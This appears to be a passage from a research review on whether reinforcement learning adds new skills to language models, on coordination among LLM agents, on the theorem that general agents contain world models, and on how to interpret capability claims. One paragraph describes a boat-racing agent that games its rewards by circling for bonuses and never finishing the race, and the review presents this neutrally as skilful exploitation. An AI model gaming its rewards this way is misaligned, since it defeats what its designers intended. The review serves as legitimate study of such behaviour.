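The wording of the prompt can also exaggerate the gains from training. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 0% on MATH-500 with R1-Zero's prompt format, 50.6% with Qwen's own format and 69.0% with the question alone. Training that only taught the model to cope with an awkward format could therefore look like a large gain in reasoning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat a properly prompted base model before anyone credits it with better reasoning.

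### Evidence for new skills

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that reinforcement learning can add a skill. They turned a 2010 puzzle game about sorting robots into a programming language that no model could have seen, then wrote new puzzles for it. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters failed all 12,800 attempts, 128 on each of 100 test puzzles, so its true success rate was very probably below 1 in 4,000.

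The model learned nothing when Sun and colleagues rewarded only complete solutions, because every attempt failed. They therefore started training with partial credit for each test case that a program passed. After about 100 steps, the model had begun to produce complete solutions, though in fewer than 1% of attempts. The researchers then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate changed little for roughly 450 more steps, then rose sharply, and the final model solved all the test puzzles.

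The model went from no successes in 12,800 attempts to solving everything, and "strengthening" is a poor description of that change. It may have combined programming ideas it already had, but people learn most new skills in the same way. The skills learned in these experiments did have limits. On programs that simulate bouncing balls, trained models could handle harder versions and combinations of familiar problems, but did poorly when a problem needed a qualitatively different approach.

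Partial credit also helped in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), raising the probability of a behaviour from about 0.5% to nearly 50% where all-or-nothing rewards had failed. Even before this training, a model with a 0.5% success rate has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, so the result is better evidence about how to train a rare behaviour than about how to create one.

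*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems that a base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during training, while the model lost the ability to solve a growing number of others, so the total number solved can stay flat despite these gains. But luck alone would produce some apparent gains. A problem that the base model solves once in 500 attempts will often go unsolved in one batch of 256 and has a 40% chance of being solved in the next. Sampling the base model again would show how many of the gains are due to luck.

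Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen worked examples of two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts. Models that knew each part but had seen no combinations did not improve at all, which conflicts with an earlier study. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on two-part problems, and it solved 69% of three-part problems, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Trained models handled more numbers than they had practised on and unfamiliar arrangements of the calculation, but some arrangements stayed difficult.

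The training history explains some of these disagreements. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning straight from a pretraining checkpoint raised the success rate both on the first attempt and within 32 attempts. When the model had already been trained on correct solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mainly improved the first attempt. The length of training may also matter. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that ProRL, an unusually long training run, extended what a model could solve on some tasks but plateaued on others.

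That overview also cites a theoretical result that standard reinforcement learning can't lead to answers that the base model would never give. This restricts very little in practice, because a language model gives almost every possible text a nonzero probability. Yue and colleagues note that even random typing would find a correct solution after astronomically many attempts. Whether a skill counts as new therefore depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed.

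I think the evidence now shows that reinforcement learning can add skills. But when rewards are all-or-nothing and the model can already solve the problems sometimes, most of the improvement seems to come from strengthening what it already does. Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, working on short problems with checkable answers. Kou and colleagues note that their study did not test training at the scale of the leading models.

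Strengthening existing abilities could still explain much of the progress on long tasks. Suppose a task has 50 independent steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task about once in 200 attempts. At 99.5% per step, it will finish 78% of the time. Someone who saw only the completion rates would think the model had gained a new ability to carry out plans, even though it could already do each step. To find out whether it also forms better plans, researchers would have to test planning separately from execution, for example by having the base model and the trained model carry out each other's plans.

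### Groups of language model agents

Language models can also work in groups, where a prompt can produce behaviour that looks like trained teamwork. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied groups in a guessing game. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes the version with ten agents. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the sum has to match a hidden target. The agents aren't told how many others there are or what the others guessed. After each round, they are all told only whether the sum was too high or too low.

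It is surprisingly hard for identical agents to make their guesses add up to a target. Suppose the target is 100 and ten agents each guess 12, for a total of 120. If they all lower their guesses by 5 when told "too high", the total drops to 70. If they all raise them by 5 when told "too low", it returns to 120, and the cycle can repeat forever. If only four agents lower their guesses, the total is exactly 100. The agents need a common aim, but they also need to behave differently from each other.

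Riedl randomly assigned groups of agents to three kinds of prompt: plain instructions, a separate persona for each agent, or personas plus an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Riedl then measured *synergy*, which is information that several agents' behaviour carries jointly but not separately. For example, seeing only one of two tossed coins doesn't reveal whether they match.

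High synergy alone doesn't prove coordination, since all the agents react to the same feedback. As a control, an experimenter can randomly swap the agents' guesses within each round, which leaves every total unchanged but destroys any stable roles. If the measure stays the same, it wasn't detecting roles. Shuffling guesses across rounds instead tests whether timing matters, but Papadopoulos and Psannis showed that this kind of control can make a shared trend look like a real link. Guesses that gradually approach a target could share such a trend.

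With plain instructions, the groups showed strong synergy over time but little alignment between agents. Telling agents to think about the others made their collective behaviour more stable. Performance improved only when agents combined a shared direction with distinct roles. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* compares the instruction to a control that moves the group out of a "chaotic regime". A simpler reading is that the instruction stopped the agents from all correcting the same error at once.

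Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so the differences between groups are good evidence that prompts can produce coordination. The experiment compared instructions, not stages of training, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning can produce coordination too. The same applies to the light-signalling game that Hayler and colleagues studied, in which a short text of general principles was enough to make pairs of models choose the safe option.

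To test whether training teaches coordination, researchers would need to train language models together on a team reward, then compare them with their earlier checkpoints under the same plain instructions. They could then replace half the group in Riedl's game with agents from a separate training run. Agents that had only learned fixed roles, such as "always be one of the four who move", would probably overshoot again, while agents that had learned to adjust to a group would settle into new roles after a few rounds.

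## Theory and the argument over interpretation

The experiments so far each concern particular agents, but a theorem can cover every agent that performs well enough, whatever its design or training. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent able to reach a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment. This includes model-free agents, which are not given a component for making such predictions. The theorem does not settle whether capable agents plan.

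### A world model in every general agent

The theorem bears on an old dispute over whether an intelligent agent needs a model of the world. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent could simply react to what it senses. The influential "good regulator" theorem of 1970 had seemed to show the opposite, that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that the earlier theorem shows only that a good controller responds to each situation in a fixed way, which is true even of a controller that always does the same thing.

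The theorem assumes a simple environment with a finite number of states. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and the chances of each outcome never change. A goal is a list of conditions to meet in order, such as "get to the kitchen at some point, then turn on the dishwasher at the next step", or a choice between several such lists. The depth of a goal is the number of conditions in its longest list. The agent receives the goal as an input and never acts at random. For every goal up to some depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, it has to succeed at least 90% as often as the best possible agent would.

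By a world model, Richens and colleagues mean an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They proved that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can calculate an estimate P̂ for every such transition, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose an action works half the time and δ is 0.1. If the agent can handle goals of depth 51, the estimate is off by at most 10.5 percentage points, and at depth 501 by at most 3.3. For a rare outcome with a probability of 1%, the error at depth 51 can be as large as 2.1 points, more than the probability itself, so the agent may not have learned that the outcome is possible.

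The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. For example, a robot might have a button that opens a hatch 70% of the time, and an experimenter might want to work out this figure from the robot's behaviour. The experimenter gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can move left, then press the button ten times and have the hatch open at most r times. Or it can move right, then press the button ten times and have the hatch open more than r times. After its first move, the robot can't influence how often the hatch opens, so it should start with the move that goes with the likelier outcome.

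If r is 6, there is a 65% chance that the hatch will open more than 6 times, so a perfect robot moves right. If r is 7, there is a 62% chance that it will open at most 7 times, so the robot moves left. A perfect robot switches at exactly 7 only if the hatch opens on about 65% to 74% of attempts. With 100 presses, this range narrows to about one percentage point. A less reliable robot may switch a little too early or too late, so the error also depends on δ. The experimenter can reconstruct the whole model by repeating this for every state, action and outcome, without looking inside the network.

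Recovering the probabilities requires an agent whose goals involve several steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can recover them from an agent that only has to meet its goal at the next step, even if the agent is perfect. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is.

They tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The result may hold for less reliable agents than the theorem covers, though this environment was tiny.

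Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe. For agents that act partly at random, δ has to be below one half, because an agent that knew nothing about the hatch could choose its first move by tossing a coin. It would win half of its bets, which is at least half as often as a perfect agent would. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to handle only goals with two alternative lists, a tiny fraction of all the goals of a given depth.

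### From a model to a plan

Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy encodes a world model. Their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan or for anything else. The robot with the hatch could follow a single stored rule, "move left if r is 7 or more, and otherwise move right". An experimenter could work out from this rule that the hatch opens about 70% of the time. But a robot that follows the rule never forms or evaluates a sequence of future actions, so it doesn't meet Bush and colleagues' three conditions for planning. Training would have produced the rule by making losing bets less likely.

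A defender of planning could reply that stored rules soon become impractical. As Cifuentes notes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no agent could store a separate answer for each one. It would have to work out its answers, and planning with a model is an obvious way to do so. This is a good reason to expect planning in very general agents, but it is an argument from efficiency and does not follow from the theorem. The proof uses only a small set of goals for each transition, which a short list of rules could cover. A network might also learn a shortcut such as "compare r with 70% of the presses", which would work for any number of presses without simulating them.

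An agent can also have a model and plan badly with it, as DreamerV2 did in the tests by Wan and colleagues.

The theorem also gives no guarantee about the agents discussed most in this report. The Sokoban player always has the same goal. XLand's goals are conditions to keep true, not steps to complete in order, and its agents failed some hand-written tasks completely. The evidence that the Sokoban player has learned part of a transition model comes from inspecting its weights, not from the theorem.

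The phrase "world model" is also easy to overinterpret. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term surprisingly ambiguous, since researchers use it for predictive models, video generators and learned simulators, among other things. In the theorem, it means only a set of probabilities that an outsider can calculate from the agent's choices.

### Morgan's canon and Clever Hans

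When a stored rule and a plan would lead to the same choices, many researchers assume the agent is using the stored rule until someone shows otherwise. Psychologists who study animals call this policy Morgan's canon, after the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, who proposed in 1894 that nobody should credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain its behaviour.

The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with a hoof. In tests by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, Hans usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst found that people leaned forward slightly after asking a question and involuntarily moved their heads when Hans reached the right number. Hans had learned to start and stop tapping at these signals.

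In several studies, what looks like cooperation may have a simpler explanation. The apparent pack hunters that Atif and Atif studied may each have been chasing the nearest prey, and XLand's agents may have avoided conflict only because they preferred purple spheres.

Pfungst tested Hans in conditions where a horse that calculated would behave differently from one that watched people. He didn't dismiss the idea of a calculating horse just because a simpler explanation existed. Used this way, the canon is valuable because it makes researchers look for rival explanations.

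Morgan's canon, the rule of preferring explanations that involve "lower" mental processes, is much less useful for choosing between untested explanations, because it is unclear which processes in a neural network are lower. The Sokoban-playing network extends routes with kernels that work identically on every square. Storing a separate response for each of the many possible layouts would take far more memory, so planning may be the simpler explanation here.

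### Unfair comparisons with people

Critics can also go wrong by overrating people. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this bias *anthropofabulation*, judging nonhumans against an exaggerated picture of human thought. Buckner recommends Morgan's canon to guard against crediting machines with too much, and Hume's dictum to guard against crediting them with too little. Hume's dictum is the principle that the same behaviour in people and animals calls for the same explanation.

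Buckner discusses an agent that exploited the rewards in a boat-racing game by driving in endless circles to collect bonus items, never finishing the race. Critics take such cases as evidence that agents don't understand their tasks. Buckner compares them to human players of *Fallout 4*, who spent twelve hours at a stretch building and dismantling copper statues because this earned them a few experience points each time. Nobody concludes that these players misunderstood the game, because they were skillfully exploiting rewards that its designers had balanced badly.

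People's accounts of their own reasoning are also less reliable than they seem. In experiments on "choice blindness", a researcher asks someone to choose between options, secretly swaps the chosen option for another, and then asks why they chose it. Most people readily explain a choice they never made. Being able to explain an action as part of a plan therefore doesn't show that a person planned it, since they may have made up the explanation afterwards.

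Buckner also distrusts the words "real" and "genuine", which critics can redefine whenever a machine passes a test. Children don't really learn to walk if "real" learning requires the learner to give a formal justification, as some critics define it.

These arguments work well against anyone who dismisses a skill because it is a by-product of reward. They don't address the main objections to the XLand films, which are the missing counts and baselines. Those objections would also apply to a film of a person throwing slabs at a ledge. Buckner's argument also explicitly leaves open whether neural networks' strategies carry over to very different tasks, which is central to the dispute over XLand.

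### Can a heuristic be a capability?

A model can have a real capability by using a heuristic, though people often treat "it's only a heuristic" and "it's a real capability" as opposing verdicts. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* with the example of Kevin, who has to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If Kevin calls the shabby vases forgeries, and the forgeries in the test happen to be the shabby vases, he gets a perfect score. But he can't detect forgeries in general, because he would miss a forgery in good condition. If a rule of thumb gave the right answer for every vase, however, Harding and Sharadin would say that Kevin can detect forgeries by means of a heuristic.

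"Heuristic" describes how an agent does something, while "capability" describes how reliably it does it and in what conditions. The two descriptions conflict only when someone claims that the agent is capable in conditions where the heuristic doesn't work. Clever Hans reliably gave the right answer when he could see someone who knew it. The mistake was to expect the horse to succeed without such a person. Similarly, Shah's prediction that XLand's agents would fail elsewhere is compatible with calling them capable within XLand.

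Researchers can find the limits of a heuristic by testing cases where it gives the wrong answer. Harding and Sharadin describe how the language model BERT did well on a test of whether one statement follows from another, largely by using three heuristics. One was to classify a statement as following from another whenever the two shared enough words. When researchers wrote examples in which these heuristics fail, BERT's performance fell.

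One failure doesn't disprove a capability either. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour over groups of similar test cases. It treats a single failure as an observation rather than a diagnosis, because an ambiguous question or a chance error could have caused it.

### Could the XLand agent lead before it was fine-tuned?

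More detailed accounts of capability can lead to different conclusions about the same agent. The XLand agent, for example, led a follower to the right floor only after fine-tuning. Under the definition used so far, it acquired the capability during fine-tuning, at least in that task.

Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. They count a model as trying to do something if this is the best explanation of its output, without assuming that models have intentions. One test they suggest is whether the output changes when relevant parts of the input change, but not when irrelevant parts change. For example, a user tells a language model to answer 57 to every question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers correctly, but it would still answer 57 if the user changed 34 to 35, so it isn't trying to add.

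Their account was developed for language models and does not settle how to test whether an agent trained by reinforcement learning is trying to do a task. In the follower task, an experimenter could move the target floor and see whether the agent's route changes. If the agent wandered the same way wherever the floor was, it wasn't trying to lead, so its failure wouldn't be evidence that it couldn't lead.

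The experimenter would then have to find conditions in which the agent does try. If the agent's goal were to stand on the target floor itself, both players would probably end up there, but only by coincidence, since the agent would walk there even if it were alone. Harding and Sharadin mention an amended version of their account that might count this as being able to lead. It says an agent is able to do something if it could bring it about by trying to do something else that is available to it. The XLand agent would then have been able to lead all along, because it could walk to a floor. But they count an action as available only if the model is likely to perform it in that situation, so whether the agent can lead depends on whether the experimenter may change its goal.

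Accounts differ on what fine-tuning shows about a model's prior abilities. Harding and Sharadin treat the fine-tuned model as a new one, but they accept success after very little extra training as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. The XLand agent's fine-tuning was very short compared with its earlier training. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead calls an ability *latent* if prompting or steering can bring it out and *absent* if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. On that definition, the need for fine-tuning counts against a prior ability unless prompting or steering can also bring it out.

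The evidence from low-compute fine-tuning is weak in this case, because the extra training still amounts to about five months of play at normal speed. That is plenty of time to learn something as simple as walking to the right floor.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, interprets failures using a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an unsupported object floats than at one in which it rests on a surface. They seem to expect unsupported objects to fall, but their poor hand control hides this. A failure can also reflect missing competence. Chimpanzees can't produce human speech, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim sign language. Nim learned some words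 but not the grammar, which made it safer to conclude that he lacked the underlying ability.

Firestone compares the minds of people and machines, but the method also suits the XLand agent. The agent may have failed because it can't see the other player's goal. An experimenter could look for hidden competence in the network's value estimate, much as psychologists measure how long babies stare. If the estimate rose whenever the other player followed the agent towards the target floor, the network would have registered progress that the agent didn't exploit. Without such a test, the failure doesn't show whether the agent lacks the competence. The success after fine-tuning doesn't show whether the agent already had it, because fine-tuning may have added it, whereas the puppet show was only a different way of measuring the babies.

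*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) infers an agent's abilities from its performance across several tasks rather than one. An agent that fails to find a reward that has gone behind a wall may not know that hidden objects still exist, may have forgotten where the reward went, or may be unable to get there. If the agent does well on other tasks that require memory and navigation, the first explanation becomes the most likely.

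Burden and colleagues turned this reasoning into a statistical model and applied it to 68 agents on 69 tasks from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents had to find rewards in a 3D arena. They estimated each agent's navigation ability, its visual ability, any bias towards the left or right, and the unexplained variation in its results. In the model, the chance that an agent's navigation is good enough depends on its ability minus the difficulty of the route, and vision works similarly. The model multiplies the two chances because good eyesight is useless to an agent that can't move purposefully. Agents with middling abilities sometimes differed noticeably in whether their navigation or vision was stronger, which a single overall score would hide.

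The XLand agent could already get to floors and find players, so this method would probably trace its failure to not working out how the other player responds. The method would also lead to a more cautious conclusion after fine-tuning, because the agent may have learned only to walk to that floor. A task in which the player runs away from the agent would help test this, since the agent would have to approach from the side opposite the floor and drive the player onto it.

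The method requires researchers to decide in advance which abilities each task needs. If they leave one out, they will wrongly attribute failures of that ability to another. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) offers a more direct check for models that process both text and images. It compares a model's performance on a task when the tester supplies correct answers, wrong answers or no answers to the preceding steps. This comparison would be difficult with the XLand agent, whose input has no place for information about another player's goal.

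The right account therefore depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to use the agent as it is needs to know that it doesn't lead the other player, while someone worried about what others could do with it needs to know that 30 minutes of further training is enough to change that. A report can serve both readers by saying that the agent does not lead the other player when given this goal, but does so after 100 million steps of practice. This leaves open whether the original agent "had" the capability.

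### When "cooperates" and "plans" are the right words

In *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, Shevlin and Halina (2019) see little problem with using some psychological terms in AI. "Memory" has a separate technical meaning in computing, and "learning" is broad enough to cover machines. They advise more caution with terms such as "awareness", "agency" and "theory of mind" (the ability to attribute mental states to others), because psychologists still disagree about when these terms apply even to animals.

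In 1978, researchers asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, and soon found that an animal could pass many tests by following a rule about behaviour. For example, a chimpanzee might predict that a person will look for food in the box where the person saw it placed, without any idea that the person has a belief. A neural network called ToMnet, trained only by observing other agents in a simple grid world, later passed a standard test of this kind. Shevlin and Halina think psychologists would describe ToMnet as reading behaviour, not minds. They consider the result important because it demonstrates that reading behaviour is enough to pass the test.

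Some words also imply approval or moral judgment. For example, more cooperation in XLand's version of Chicken would have left the pair worse off, according to the published payoffs, even though "a rise in cooperation" sounds like an improvement.

It is fairly safe to say that an agent "plans" if the writer defines the word, because computer scientists have long used it for programs that search through possible actions. Researchers need evidence that the agent evaluates sequences of future actions and acts on them, or at least that its behaviour is hard to explain as stored responses. "Cooperates" is harder to justify, since it can mean choosing an option labelled cooperative, helping a partner, or pursuing a shared aim. To show that an agent helps, researchers need evidence that its partner or team does better because of what it does. To show that it pursues a shared aim, they would also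 need evidence that it adjusts when its partner does something unexpected.

Some results from earlier experiments support the following descriptions.

| Finding | Description it supports | Richer claim, and the evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Predators usually approach the same prey but gain nothing extra as a pair | "They converge on the same prey" | "They coordinate": a catch rate higher than their separate skills explain |
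| Hanabi agents score about 24 out of 25 with their own partners and 2.5 with others | "They cooperate with partners who share their code" | "They can cooperate with strangers": good scores with separately trained partners |
| ForageWorld agents go back to food patches by fairly direct routes | "They return to places where they found food" | "They plan routes": an immediate detour around a newly discovered wall |
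| The Sokoban player builds routes, erases blocked ones and follows the rest | "It plans routes for boxes" | "It chooses the most rewarding plan": a comparison of the routes' expected rewards |

Shevlin and Halina also suggest inventing new terms for what machines do, because familiar ones can hide unfamiliar processes. A good example is "path channel", which Taufeeque and colleagues use for the parts of the Sokoban network that store planned moves. The term describes a mechanism without suggesting that the network imagines anything.

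The word "leads" in the follower task needs the same care. It is a fair description if the fine-tuned agent stops and waits when the other player falls behind. If the agent walks to the floor the same way whether or not anyone follows, it would be more accurate to write that the agent walks there and the other player follows.
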